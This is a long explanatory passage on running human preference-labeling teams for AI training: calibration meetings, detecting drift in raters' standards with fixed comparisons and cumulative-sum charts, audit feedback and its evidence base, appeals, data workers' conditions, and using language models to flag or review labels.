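Raters may come out of a meeting agreeing because they have learned what the senior person likes. The examiner studies can't rule this out, because most of them define accuracy as closeness to a senior examiner's mark. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* points out that exam boards' monitoring implicitly treats the principal examiner's marks as absolutely correct. In the experiment by Raikes and colleagues, a new examiner who copied the senior examiner's marking while privately thinking it was wrong would have been counted as having improved.

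There is some evidence that rank affects how people experience these meetings. History examiners whose principal examiner laid down the rules rated discussion at 4.0 out of 7, compared with 5.7 among those who had no meeting. Knoch et al., writing about online training, note that large face-to-face sessions can feel intimidating, which can make the training less effective. But the experiments don't show that a meeting makes people follow the leader more closely. Consensual and top-down meetings produced similar reliability among history examiners. In psychology, new examiners who met the senior examiners were further from the senior examiners' marks on essays than new examiners who stayed at home.

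A client who wants one house style is paying for raters to conform, but only to the client's standard. The loudest rater in a calibration meeting does not speak for the client, and a senior rater may not either, so the person who owns the guidelines should make the rulings.

Bringing raters' judgments together is a mistake if the client wants to know what a range of people prefer. If ten raters split six to four before the meeting and nine to one after it, the team has lost some of the disagreement it paid to collect. The team can still hold meetings about factual errors and the meaning of the instructions, but it should not discuss tone and length in them.

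A team can check whether its raters agree because they share a written standard or because they have picked up the senior rater's taste. In one check, the senior rater labels the second test set privately, and nobody discusses it. If the others move towards her choices even on comparisons that no written ruling covers, they have probably picked up her taste. The team can also send the rulings to a few raters who missed the meeting and have them label the same set. If those raters agree with the group about as well as those who attended, the standard is in the guidelines, and new raters can learn it by reading them.

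Meetings may be most useful for working out rules that don't exist yet. The examiners in these experiments already had a mark scheme, so their meetings only had to pass on a standard, and written materials did that about as well. A preference team often has no rule yet for legal claims or wrong dates, and people have to argue about real cases before anyone can write one. OpenAI's summarization team talked through its disagreements before drafting instructions. The exam evidence suggests that three or four people could have that discussion and send everyone else the result.

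## How do standards drift, and how can a team notice?

Raters may apply a ruling such as "a wrong date counts for more than a better tone" differently in June than they did in March, even if its wording in the guidelines stays the same. But a change in labels from one month to the next does not by itself show that the raters' standard has moved.

Sometimes one rater's standards drift. After reading hundreds of formal letters, she may start to treat confident legal language as a sign of quality. She then agrees with her colleagues less often on any comparisons they share.

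Sometimes the whole team's standards drift together, reviewers included, because they discuss the same hard cases and pick up habits from each other. The team can't detect this from its agreement rate. Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of choosing the friendlier of two emails to a landlord in March and a 30% chance in June. Two raters agree 58% of the time in both months (0.7² + 0.3²), although the team's preference has reversed. If the chance rises from 60% to 80% instead, agreement rises from 52% to 68%, and the drift looks like an improvement. Reviewers whose standards have drifted with the raters' will miss it in audits too.

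Sometimes only the material has changed. As models improve, they produce fewer obviously bad responses, so comparisons get closer and agreement falls. In OpenAI's summarization project, the first 47,000 or so training comparisons included none between two summaries from the same model trained by reinforcement learning. About half of the last 17,600 were of this kind, and the researchers themselves agreed on these only about 65% of the time. Agreement probably fell even if every rater was as careful as before.

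A team can tell these cases apart if it keeps some comparisons of a fixed kind in the work:

| What changed | Agreement within the team | Choices on fixed comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's standard | Usually falls for that rater | Change for that rater |
| The whole team's standard | May fall, stay the same or rise | Change across the team |
| Prompts or models | May fall or rise | Stay about the same |

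### How far examiners move

Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, distinguished drift within a scoring session from differences between sessions. Later studies have found both.

The clearest evidence of drift within a session comes from a medical school exam. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022) studied examiners who scored the same recordings of students in between live candidates, some early in the session and others late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the recordings averaged 19.9 points when they came early and 18.6 when they came late. But the session's scores as a whole showed no trend, so the exam would have seemed free of drift without the recordings.

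They also cite two exams in which scores moved in opposite directions. In one, scores rose by an average of 0.88% per station, so candidates scored nearly 9% higher at a station if they reached it last rather than first. In the other, scores fell by 0.14% per station. A team therefore can't correct for fatigue in advance, because tired raters may become either harsher or more generous.

Examiners also change from day to day. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) describes a study by Congdon and McQueen (2000) in which 16 raters scored 8,285 elementary school pupils over seven days. A Rasch model fitted separately for each day showed significant changes in how strict individual raters were, which suggests estimating strictness afresh for each occasion. Park also describes a three-month study by McKinley and Boulet (2004) of a clinical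 skills exam, in which some raters drifted significantly even though the researchers had deliberately chosen a stable group.

An exam board can correct for strictness by estimating how strict each rater is and adjusting the scores that rater gives later. Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, tested how long such estimates stay useful, using ratings from the clinical skills part of the US medical licensing exam. The adjustments could become much less useful over several months, and in some cases they became counterproductive. Park reports that they worked over one or two months but not after five or six.

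Strictness mostly cancels out when a rater compares two responses, so a preference team doesn't need to correct for it. But the team may keep other figures about each rater, such as a weight for her votes or the personal confidence thresholds that OpenAI's summarization team calculated. Those could also go out of date, and using an old weight might be worse than not weighting her votes at all.

Other kinds of drift matter more for comparisons. Myford and Wolfe's *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009) analyzed scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature. Some raters' accuracy changed significantly as the scoring went on, while others changed how they used the points on the scale. A preference rater who starts to choose "much better" more readily has also changed how she uses the scale, even if she still picks the same winners.

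Losing accuracy is probably worse than a change in strictness. Park simulated both problems and found that changes in strictness had little effect on how accurately a statistical model sorted essays into score categories, while changes in raters' ability to tell better essays from worse ones had a larger effect. For a preference team, the equivalent is a rater who stops reading carefully or checking dates.

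The evidence on drift over longer periods is mixed. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed a large group of raters on a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' strictness and consistency were unstable and difficult to predict from one exam to the next. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that drift changed students' final scores by less than one point on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points, though the company scores exams commercially and was describing its own study. The two findings can both be true if raters in a large program drift in different directions and their changes mostly cancel out. A preference team of ten can rely on this much less, and a change that all ten share doesn't cancel out at all.

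### Recalibration during clinical trials

Clinical trials have a similar problem when staff interview patients and rate their symptoms over several years. If the raters start rating the same symptoms as milder halfway through, patients may appear to have improved when they haven't.

The protocol for *Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis* describes a typical way to guard against drift. Before assessing patients, research workers must agree with the trial coordinators on more than 80% of ratings of training videos. A coordinator then double-rates each worker's real assessments until they again agree more than 80% of the time. The trial repeats these checks every four to six months, and the researchers will report reliability from at least 60 double ratings.

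The 80% pass mark would be too high for many preference tasks, since careful raters often disagree. The schedule is easier to copy, but like any check against a senior person, it misses drift when the workers follow the coordinator, because they all still pass.

Recordings with ratings agreed in advance avoid this, because the expert ratings can't drift. After initial training, raters in a study by Rothman, De Fries and colleagues (2011) scored two videotaped interviews with depressed patients. The researchers compared those scores with data collected 12 months later, checking how well raters agreed with each other and with experts. Reliability reportedly fell significantly over the year.

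Raters' standards don't always drift. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* reports on practitioners who rated how well young people were coping at home, at school and in other areas. Their total scores had an average correlation with the correct scores of 0.990 at first certification, 0.989 a year later and 0.986 after three years. These figures probably overstate the raters' consistency, because correlation doesn't fall when a rater becomes uniformly stricter, and the three-year figure covers only 193 of the original 315 people. But the results suggest that raters with a clear scale and regular recertification can hold a standard for years.

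### OpenAI's fixed comparison

A preference team can rarely prepare items with correct ratings in advance, but in 2020 OpenAI's summarization team found another way to check for drift. It worried that raters' criteria might gradually shift as new people joined and existing raters gained experience. So most batches included comparisons between a reference summary, written by the Reddit poster, and a summary from the baseline model, which had learned only by imitating such summaries. The team tracked how often raters preferred each kind.

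If the kind of posts and the two sources of summaries stay the same, raters should prefer one source over the other in about the same share of comparisons. A change would suggest that their preferences had shifted, and the team can notice it without deciding which summary was right. The team can use different comparisons each week, so raters can't simply remember their answers. It can also use the labels for training. OpenAI found that the share generally stayed constant apart from random variation.

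Raters' standards can drift even when the overall share of pairs in which they prefer the baseline stays the same. Suppose the baseline's summary is the longer one in half the pairs, and raters prefer the baseline 60% of the time whether it is longer or shorter. If they start to favor length, the baseline's share might rise to 70% where its summary is longer and fall to 50% where it is shorter, and the overall share would still be 60%. A team should therefore occasionally split the share by length and by other features that might matter to raters.

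The baseline also has to stay fixed. OpenAI's training data includes reference summaries compared with four successive small baselines, in 5,404, 12,779, 438 and 1,335 comparisons. The share of comparisons in which raters prefer the reference can change with each new baseline, even if their standards don't. A team that has to replace its baseline should run the old and new ones side by side for a few weeks to tell whether a shift comes from the new model or from the raters' standards.

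### How long a small shift takes to detect

Suppose a team includes 200 fixed comparisons a week, and raters normally prefer the baseline model in 60% of them, or 120. Even if nothing changes, the weekly share varies by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 3.5 percentage points

A simple control chart plots the share each week and raises an alarm if it is more than three standard errors from 60% (below 49.6% or above 70.4%). Limits this wide give a false alarm about once every six years.

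If the raters' standard shifts and the true share falls to 55%, the chance of an alarm in any given week is only about 7%, so the team will wait 15 weeks on average for one. Narrower limits of two standard errors would cut the wait to about 3 weeks but produce a false alarm every 20 weeks or so, and the team would probably soon start ignoring the alarms.

A cumulative sum works better for small, lasting shifts because it adds up evidence from week to week. To watch for a fall from 120 to 110, the team takes the halfway point, 115, and updates a running total:

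new total = max(0, old total + 115 − number preferring the baseline)

The total rises in weeks when fewer than 115 raters' choices favor the baseline, falls in other weeks, and never drops below zero. The team investigates when it reaches 24. Here is an invented example in which the shift happens at the start of week 3:

| Week | Choices for the baseline, out of 200 | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
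| 1 | 118 | 59% | 0 |
| 2 | 122 | 61% | 0 |
| 3 | 112 | 56% | 3 |
| 4 | 107 | 53.5% | 11 |
| 5 | 113 | 56.5% | 13 |
| 6 | 109 | 54.5% | 19 |
| 7 | 106 | 53% | 28 |

The cumulative sum raises an alarm in week 7, the fifth week of the shift. No single week comes close to the simple chart's limit of 49.6%. To catch rises as well, the team keeps a second total that adds the number preferring the baseline and subtracts 125.

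On average, the rules compare as follows (the cumulative sum's figures come from a standard approximation):

| Rule | Weeks to detect a fall to 55% | Weeks between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard errors | 15 | 320 |
| Two standard errors | 3 | 20 |
| Cumulative sum, both directions | 5 | 330 |

Both the simple chart with wide limits and the cumulative sum detect a bigger fall, to 50%, in about two weeks. A team that can manage only 50 fixed comparisons a week would need about 16 weeks to detect the fall to 55%, even using a cumulative sum with the same false alarm rate.

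The team also needs a good estimate of the normal share before it starts. Ten weeks of data (2,000 comparisons) give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. If the true share is 58% but the team sets the chart at 60%, the cumulative sum will trigger a false alarm about every 33 weeks, even when nobody's standards have drifted.

When an alarm comes, the team should look at each rater separately before it calls a meeting. If ten raters each handle 20 of the fixed comparisons and one of them goes from choosing the baseline 60% of the time to 10%, the team's share falls to 55%, the same as if everyone had dropped by 5 points. The change is easy to see in that rater's own results, where the baseline now wins about 2 times in 20 instead of 12. The team should also check whether the mix of raters has changed, since a new group with different tastes can move the share without any individual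 drifting.

### Relabeling old comparisons

A team that never set up a fixed comparison can have raters relabel some of its old comparisons without seeing the original labels. Exam boards call this trend scoring. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) explains how the choice of old items can make raters appear to have drifted.

Relabeling old comparisons can show drift where there is none if the team balances the set by the original labels. Suppose raters have a 70% chance of choosing the firm email in every comparison of a certain kind, both last year and now. The team picks 50 old comparisons labeled "firm" and 50 labeled "friendly". Raters now choose "firm" in about 35 of each group, so the total number of "firm" labels rises from 50 to about 70. It rises because "friendly" won by chance in only about 30% of the original comparisons but makes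 up half of the balanced set.

Drawing the old comparisons at random avoids the problem. If the team wants a balanced set, it needs comparisons that two people labeled at the time. Suppose that last year the second rater chose "firm" for 70% of the comparisons that the first rater had labeled "firm". If today's raters choose "firm" for about 70% of similar comparisons, there is no sign of drift. Donoghue and Sgammato tested this kind of analysis in simulations with 50 to 1,000 rescored responses. They found that it was effective and that the usual method, comparing the old and new totals, was not.

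### When to recalibrate

A team should recalibrate after every change to its guidelines, preferably before anyone labels under the new version. It should also restart its control chart, because the normal share may change. For example, a new rule that tells raters to mark down legal claims they can't verify should lead them to choose the firm email less often. If comparisons with such claims come out exactly as before, the raters may not have read the rule.

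When the chart raises an alarm, the team needs a calibration session only if several raters have changed how they judge. If just one has, it is quicker to talk to that person, and if the prompts or models have changed but the raters haven't, there is nothing to recalibrate. The session should use the comparisons on which the team's choices have changed most, so that raters can see what they are now doing differently.

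Scheduled checks are a useful backup because a chart of one overall share misses changes that cancel out. The right interval for preference labeling is unknown. Clinical trials provide a precedent for checking every four to six months, but the exam results suggest that a rater can change much sooner. It seems reasonable to relabel a random set of old comparisons every two or three months and meet only if the results have changed.

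### What to do with the labels already collected

In the example, the running total was last at zero in week 2, so the team's best guess is that the shift began in week 3. If the team collects 2,000 comparisons a week, about 10,000 labels come from the five weeks before the alarm.

Relabeling every comparison from the weeks when standards drifted would usually be a waste. Suppose that, over 50 weeks of similar comparisons, raters preferred one kind of response 55% of the time in five weeks and 60% in the rest. The overall share is 59.5%, and the gap between scores that the reward model learns falls only from 0.41 to 0.38. But the effect could be much larger for one type of prompt. To find where the labels differ, the team can have raters relabel a random sample from before and after the shift, mixed together and without dates. If the difference is mostly in emails with legal claims, the team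 can redo only those labels.

Testing programs use a similar method to compare scores from different years. In *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, raters rescored the first year's reading and writing tests so that the researchers could adjust for changes in strictness before comparing the two years. Donoghue and Sgammato describe more drastic remedies when scoring has changed on a test question. A program may have to treat it as two different questions, one for each occasion, or in extreme cases drop it from the later test. A preference team can approximate the first remedy by storing the date and guideline version with every label, which lets it train with and without the affected weeks and compare the results.

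Before correcting anything, the team should decide which period had the better standard. A cumulative sum can show that choices have changed, but not whether they have become worse. If raters have started to notice wrong dates that they used to miss, the later labels are better, and any relabeling should start with the older data.

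## How does feedback from audits change what raters do?

A control chart can show a team that one rater has started to overlook wrong dates, but she will probably keep overlooking them until somebody tells her. The team can respond with a score, a corrected label, an explanation, a conversation or a penalty, and she can learn something different from each.

### What each kind of feedback can teach

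Suppose the rater chose the firm email to the landlord because she didn't notice that it gave the wrong day, and a reviewer caught the mistake in an audit.

| Feedback | Example | What the rater can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "You matched the reviewer on 11 of 15 comparisons." | Roughly how she is doing, but not what to change |
| Corrected label | "The friendly email, not the firm one." | Which email the reviewer wanted, but not why |
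| Reason | "The firm email gives the wrong day, and accuracy comes before tone." | A rule she can apply to other comparisons |
| Conversation | She explains her choice and the reviewer responds. | Whether she slipped or misread a rule |
| Penalty | She loses a bonus or her place on the project. | That such mistakes are expensive |

A score based on few checks depends mostly on luck. Suppose a team checks 15 labels per rater each week and warns anyone who matches the reviewer on fewer than 12. If every rater matches the reviewer 85% of the time on average, the team will warn about 18% of them each week. Those raters will have averaged about 70%, and the following week they will average about 85% again even if the warning has no effect. Their manager will probably conclude that warnings work. To find out whether they do, the team would have to choose at random which low scorers to warn.

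A rater who sees only corrected labels has to guess the reasons for them, and she can easily guess wrong. Suppose she gets four corrections, and the responses in each pair also differ in five ways that didn't affect the reviewer's decisions, such as length and formatting. If each difference is equally likely to favor either response, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them shows the same pattern in all four corrections, such as the reviewer always choosing the shorter response. She might then decide that the reviewer dislikes long responses. New raters on OpenAI's summarization project learned the researchers' reasons as well as their choices, which reduces this risk.

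A penalty might be enough to stop a rater who clicks at random, but it does much less for a careful rater who doesn't know what she did wrong. Discussing the error with her takes longer, but the reviewer can learn from it too. He may find that she noticed a response had the wrong day and thought it trivial, or that the guidelines don't cover the case.

### Seeing the right answer after a mistake

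Knoch's study of language examiners gives little reason to expect individual feedback to have much effect. Experiments with crowdworkers are more useful here because they compare different ways of giving feedback.

In *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) gave about 1,900 online workers questions that took several web searches to answer. They divided the workers into five groups. Four groups did two training tasks, and then everyone could attempt five test questions.

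| Training | Workers who reached a test question | Accuracy on test questions | Training cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 48% | $0 |
| Answer two extra questions | 25% | 54% | $2.43 |
| Answer two questions, then see the right answers and an expert's solutions | 26% | 51% | $2.44 |
| Read two expert solutions | 52% | 61% | $0.20 |
| Check two other workers' solutions | 44% | 55% | $1.00 |

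The third kind of training, in which workers tried the questions and then saw the answers, is the closest to feedback from an audit. These workers were only 3 percentage points more accurate than untrained workers, which could be chance, while those who only read the expert solutions were 13 points more accurate than untrained workers. So many people dropped out that the exact gaps are unreliable. But if the least committed workers left first, the group that received feedback should have had an advantage, which makes its weak result more surprising.

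Doroudi and colleagues suspect that these workers looked only at what they had got wrong and did not study the rest of the solution. The workers were the least likely to make the common mistake of giving an intermediate answer as the final one. On an easy question where this was one of the few possible mistakes, they scored 84%, compared with 67% for untrained workers. On a question where this mistake wasn't possible, they scored 26%, compared with 43%. The explanation is speculative, but something similar could easily happen in an audit. A rater who hears that she missed a date may start checking only dates. Doroudi and colleagues suggest asking workers how the expert's approach differed from their own, and a team could similarly ask the rater to write down the reason for a correction herself.

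#### Learning from other people's work

According to Doroudi and colleagues, *Reviewing versus Doing* (Zhu, Dow and colleagues, 2014) found that, for subjective tasks such as brainstorming, reviewing other workers' output was better training than doing more tasks. On the search questions, which had right answers, the two kinds of training produced almost the same accuracy (55% and 54%), but reviewing cost less than half as much and fewer people dropped out.

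In a second experiment, Doroudi and colleagues had workers check one short solution and then one long one. These workers reached 59% accuracy, the same as those who read expert solutions. The 34 workers who happened to get a medium-length solution followed by a very long one reached 69%, though the researchers picked out this small group afterwards. The correctness of the solutions made no clear difference. A labeling team could try this at little expense by asking new raters to review old comparisons that come with detailed written justifications.

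*Learning from the Crowd* (Mamykina, Smyth and colleagues, 2016) studied workers who identified the nutrients in photographs of meals. Corrections from an expert improved their accuracy most. Seeing how many other workers had chosen each answer also helped significantly and cost very little, while direct assessments from other workers did not help. A preference team could show raters how their colleagues voted on comparisons where a response contains a factual error. It should not do this when the choice is a matter of taste, because raters in the minority may join the majority.

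Talking to a colleague may help only briefly. In experiments reported in *Working in Pairs* (2018), workers who could talk to each other did better at labeling images and transcribing text and speech, but they did no better when they later worked alone.

#### Checking your own work

In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012) asked online workers to write reviews of six products they owned. One group received no feedback, another assessed its own reviews against a checklist, and a third received an expert's rating and comments between reviews. The expert, who didn't know which group a writer belonged to, rated the reviews from 1 to 9. The averages were 5.69 without feedback, 6.01 with the expert's feedback and 6.35 with self-assessment. The difference between the last two could be due to chance.

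The expert's comments led to more rewriting than self-assessment did, with revisions changing an average of 165 characters compared with 92. But the expert spent about 60 hours assessing reviews, while the self-assessment checklist took none of her time once it was written.

The study has serious weaknesses. The dropout rate was 47% without feedback, 61% with the expert's feedback and 78% with self-assessment, and the self-assessment results come from only 20 people. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that assessment may have worked partly by driving weaker writers away. When other crowdworkers rated the same reviews, their ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

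Even so, a checklist takes little enough effort to be worth trying. Before submitting a label, a rater could confirm that she has compared the dates in both responses with the prompt. But her own estimate of how well she is doing can't replace an audit. The writers in the study rated their own reviews 7.9 on average, while the expert rated the same reviews 6.1.

### What 292 trials in health care found

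Health care has many more experiments on feedback. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026) is the newest edition of a review of randomized trials in which somebody measured health professionals' work and showed them the results. It covers 292 studies published up to June 2020, mostly of doctors. A typical study measured how often they prescribed the right treatment or ordered the right test.

The median gain in good practice was 2.7 percentage points. Good practice stayed the same or became less common in a quarter of the results, and rose by at least 8.6 points in another quarter. An analysis that gave larger studies more weight found an average gain of 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as moderate. Most of the trials combined feedback with other measures, such as teaching or reminders, and 39% had a high risk of bias.

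If feedback worked equally well on raters, someone who catches 80% of wrong dates would go on to catch about 83–86%. That gain is useful but hard to detect in a team's own data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 86.2%, a team would need to check about 570 comparisons with wrong dates from raters who received feedback and another 570 from raters who did not. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 82.7%, it would need about 3,300 from each group. In practice, both samples would need to be larger, because labels from the same rater tend to resemble each other.

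Feedback tended to work better when:

- the professionals had a lot of room for improvement
- they saw their own results, not just those of their team
- the comparison was with top performers or a benchmark
- somebody they already knew and respected was involved
- the feedback included discussion and a specific plan for improvement.

Comparing people with the average of all their colleagues made no significant difference. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects than feedback given once, possibly because hospitals keep giving feedback longest on the most stubborn problems, although the review doesn't establish this. Most of these findings come from comparing different trials, so other differences between the trials could explain them. The evidence on comparing people with their peers and pointing them to the most important problems is firmer, because some trials tested these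 directly.

A lead reviewer could follow this advice by telling the rater, "You missed 9 of the last 40 wrong dates. Our best raters miss about 2. Before you choose, check every date against the prompt." This comparison makes sense only for definite errors like wrong dates. If the team defines its best raters as the ones who agree with the reviewer most, the comparison will encourage everyone else to copy her taste.

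### Learning to please the reviewer

A rater can raise her audit score without getting better at the work. Suppose a reviewer chooses the friendlier email in 80% of comparisons of a certain kind, while a rater chooses the firmer one in 60%. If their choices are otherwise unrelated, they agree 44% of the time. Once the rater notices the pattern, she can raise their agreement to 80% by choosing the friendlier email every time, but the team then no longer learns what she prefers.

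The team can check whether a rater has learned to spot errors or only to match the first reviewer's preference for friendlier emails by having a second reviewer, who gives the rater no feedback, label the same comparisons privately. Suppose the second reviewer chooses the friendlier email 40% of the time and agreed with the rater on 52% of comparisons before the feedback. If the rater now always chooses the friendlier email, that agreement will fall to 40% while agreement with the first reviewer rises. A rater who had learned to spot errors should agree more often with both reviewers.

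Some scoring rules reward raters for avoiding a choice. Suppose a team uses a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" and counts a label as wrong if it is more than two points from the reviewer's. A rater who marks every comparison "about the same" is never counted as wrong. The reviewers on the Polish project watched for too many ties, which would catch a rater who did this every time. They would find it harder to notice one who chooses the middle only when she is unsure what the reviewer wants. Scoring only definite errors removes most of the incentive, because a rater who honestly prefers the response the reviewer didn't is not penalized for saying so.

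### The tone of feedback and the people who leave

In *Managing by Feedback*, the economist Jinci Liu (2025) used language models to classify more than 200 million comments that reviewers wrote on programmers' code. Some teams assigned reviewers at random, so Liu could estimate the effect of getting a reviewer who tended to write a particular kind of comment. In the month after receiving toxic feedback, programmers wrote 42.9% less new code for their teams, and they were less likely to stay with their firm over the next two years. Respectful criticism, which included blunt comments such as "This is bad code", did far less harm.

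Liu also found that specific, constructive comments lowered the quality of new code. Programmers rewrote 49.2% more lines of old code after receiving them, which probably left less time and attention for new work. A labeling team could have the same problem if it returns every overturned label for correction, especially without allowing extra time. Programming is very different from labeling, and most of these programmers were long-term employees, so the size of the effects may not carry over to raters.

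Praise improved the quality of new code by 6.4%. Reviewers can easily forget to give it in an audit, because they normally write to a rater only when something is wrong.

Comparing people with high performers may also drive some of them away, even though Cochrane's results support doing so. In field experiments in an online labor market, Horton and Zeckhauser (2018) found that workers who saw the output of very productive peers produced more, but some of them quit. If those who leave are careful but slow, a labeling team may lose raters it would want to keep.

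Strict penalties are particularly hard on good raters when reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly overturns 10% of correct labels, a rater who makes no errors has a 21% chance of getting through 15 checks without an overturned label. If the team removes people after one failed check, it will lose most of its best raters within a few weeks.

### What data workers report

Some data workers fear this kind of rule. In 2026, the news site bianet interviewed a freelance communications expert who had evaluated AI output for a leading lab through a labor broker. It calls her Victoria because she asked it not to publish her real name, citing confidentiality clauses in her contract. She said that guidelines kept changing and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. Some had written "No DMs!" on their profiles. Her colleagues openly worried that one poorly rated task could end their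 access to the project.

The client also cut the time allowed for each task, and workers weren't paid for tasks that ran over. The project then took on so many people that Victoria, who had been billing 20 hours a week, billed three hours in her last two weeks. She left after a little over two months. This is one worker's account, and the article describes her employer only as a digital talent broker, so it includes no company reply. The account shows what workers feared but doesn't establish how often anyone lost access over one bad rating.

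A second worker, whom bianet calls Deniz, had a better experience with human team leaders at Yandex, the Russian search company. But after two years, he and the other 29 people on his team learned by email that the project was over. Good ratings offer little security if the work can end without notice, and this may weaken any incentive based on them.

A larger survey suggests that poor preparation is common. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 2025) draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 in-depth interviews. In the survey, 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Among those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Workers also complained of unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work. These percentages may not hold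 for data workers in general, because a union and an advocacy group ran the survey and workers with grievances may have been more willing to take part. The survey also covered many kinds of data work besides preference labeling.

If raters are in this position, a low audit score may reflect problems with the project more than with their work. A team should check whether a rater had the current guidelines and enough time before it treats her mistakes as carelessness.

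### How an appeal should work

An appeal lets a rater challenge an overturned label. A reasonable procedure for preference labels would be:

1. The rater receives the reviewer's choice and a reason that names a fact, an instruction or a guideline.
2. She has a few working days to reply in a sentence or two. The label doesn't count against her in the meantime.
3. A second reviewer, who had no part in the audit, judges the comparison blind and then reads both reasons without names.
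4. The second reviewer upholds the correction, restores the rater's label, or finds that a careful rater could have chosen either response. In the last case, the rater's label also stands.
5. Both the rater and the first reviewer receive the decision and the reason for it. If the guidelines were unclear, their owner changes them.

If 50 raters each appeal one label a week and the second reviewer needs ten minutes for each, she spends more than eight hours a week on appeals. Raters need time to write them too, and may not appeal if that time is unpaid. Workers in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity earned a median of $15 an hour, and a worker paid that rate would lose $1.25 by spending five minutes on an unpaid appeal. Few people would give that up to correct one label unless a penalty depended on it. The team should pay for reasonable appeals, and could set a weekly limit so that nobody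 disputes every correction.

#### What successful appeals reveal about reviewers

A high success rate can mean that reviewers make many mistakes, but it can also mean that raters appeal only when they are certain to win. Return to the reviewer who, in a batch of 1,000, overturned 40 of the 50 bad labels and 95 (10%) of the good ones. Suppose raters appeal half of the wrong decisions and a tenth of the right ones, and the second reviewer always decides correctly. Another reviewer catches as many bad labels but wrongly overturns only 2% of good ones:

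| | Overturns 10% of good labels | Overturns 2% of good labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels overturned | 135 | 59 |
| Appeals | 52 | 14 |
| Successful appeals | 48 | 10 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 92% | 71% |
| Share of all overturned labels restored on appeal | 36% | 17% |

The better reviewer still loses 71% of appeals. If the raters she checked were more timid and appealed only two clear mistakes, she would lose 100%. The last row is a better guide because it divides successful appeals by all the reviewer's corrections. It gives only a minimum error rate, since some raters accept wrong decisions without appealing.

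To estimate the rest, the team can have the second reviewer judge a random sample of the overturned labels that nobody appealed. For the first reviewer in the table, 83 such labels remain, and 47 of them were good. A sample of 30 would contain about 17 good labels, which suggests that about 57% of the 83 were good. Adding the 48 successful appeals gives about 95 wrong decisions, though this estimate could be off by about 12.

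The team should also look at why appeals succeed. If most successful appeals involve one reviewer who misses facts, somebody needs to talk to her. If several reviewers lose appeals about legal claims, the guidelines probably need a clearer rule. If the second reviewer often finds either response acceptable, the first reviewers are overturning labels based on personal taste.

Publishing reversal rates within the team might make reviewers more careful. *Crowd Guilds* found in an experiment that crowdworkers assessed each other's work more accurately and less generously when their own reputations were attached to the assessments. But a reviewer can also keep her reversal rate low by overturning very few of the raters' labels. Raters have no reason to appeal when she lets their mistakes through, so the team still has to test her with planted errors.

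## Can a language model take over a layer of review?

A team can use a language model to review preference labels in four ways, which leave people with very different amounts of control:

| Role | What the model does with the emails to the landlord | Who chooses the label |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Marks the label because the chosen email gives the wrong day | A human reviewer |
| Comment | Shows the rater a reminder to check the day before she submits | The rater |
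| Extra vote | Picks an email, and the team counts this with the raters' choices | The majority |
| Decide unless unsure | Picks an email, and passes the comparison on if its confidence is low | Usually the model |

Most of the evidence for these roles comes from tasks with right answers.

### Flagging labels for a person to check

Scale AI has two experts solve each reasoning problem blind, and it added a flagging step to this process. Two language models solve the problem separately. If they disagree with each other or with the expert, they exchange arguments and a third model gives a verdict. On the company's most advanced dataset, the step caught 82% of incorrect answers, compared with 23% for a single model. Scale AI, which sells this kind of data, reported the figures itself. Each problem had a right answer, and half the answers in the test were wrong by design.

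False alarms matter as much as the catch rate. On average, the debate wrongly flagged correct answers 29 percentage points more often than a single model did, so its average false alarm rate must be at least 29%. Suppose a model with these two rates checks 1,000 comparisons, 50 of which have bad labels. It flags 41 bad labels and about 276 good ones, so 87% of its flags are false alarms. A careful reviewer could find 41 of the 50 errors by reading about 317 comparisons instead of 1,000. But if the team deleted every flagged label, it would lose about 276 good ones.

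Each flag should cite a fact, an instruction or a guideline, as a human reviewer's correction should, so that the person checking it can tell an error from the model's preference.

### Commenting while the rater works

Scale AI also gave its experts live hints about possible mistakes, without revealing the answer. Only 15% of contributors engaged with the hints. Of those, 87% changed a wrong answer to the right one, but people who already suspected a mistake may have been the most likely to look at the hints.

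*Skywork-Reward-V2* offers some evidence from preference data. The Skywork team had the same annotators curate three sets of comparisons with different amounts of help, then trained a reward model on each. The average benchmark score rose from 71.0 by:

- 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses
- 1.1 points when they also saw a model's notes on what a good response needed
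- 3.2 points when they followed the full protocol, with search engines and language models to help them.

Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the notes alone may have made no difference. The full protocol probably helped, but benchmark scores can't show whether it also moved annotators towards the models' preferences.

Deferring to the model is a real risk when the task is subjective. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 410 people tagged quotations from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Those who saw a model's suggestions anchored on them, which significantly changed the mix of labels. They felt more confident but were no faster. On the main dataset, they took 66 to 91 seconds per item, compared with 54 for people without suggestions, though they also had an extra question to answer. They failed simple comprehension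 checks about as often as everyone else, so a team can't rely on such checks to reveal deference.

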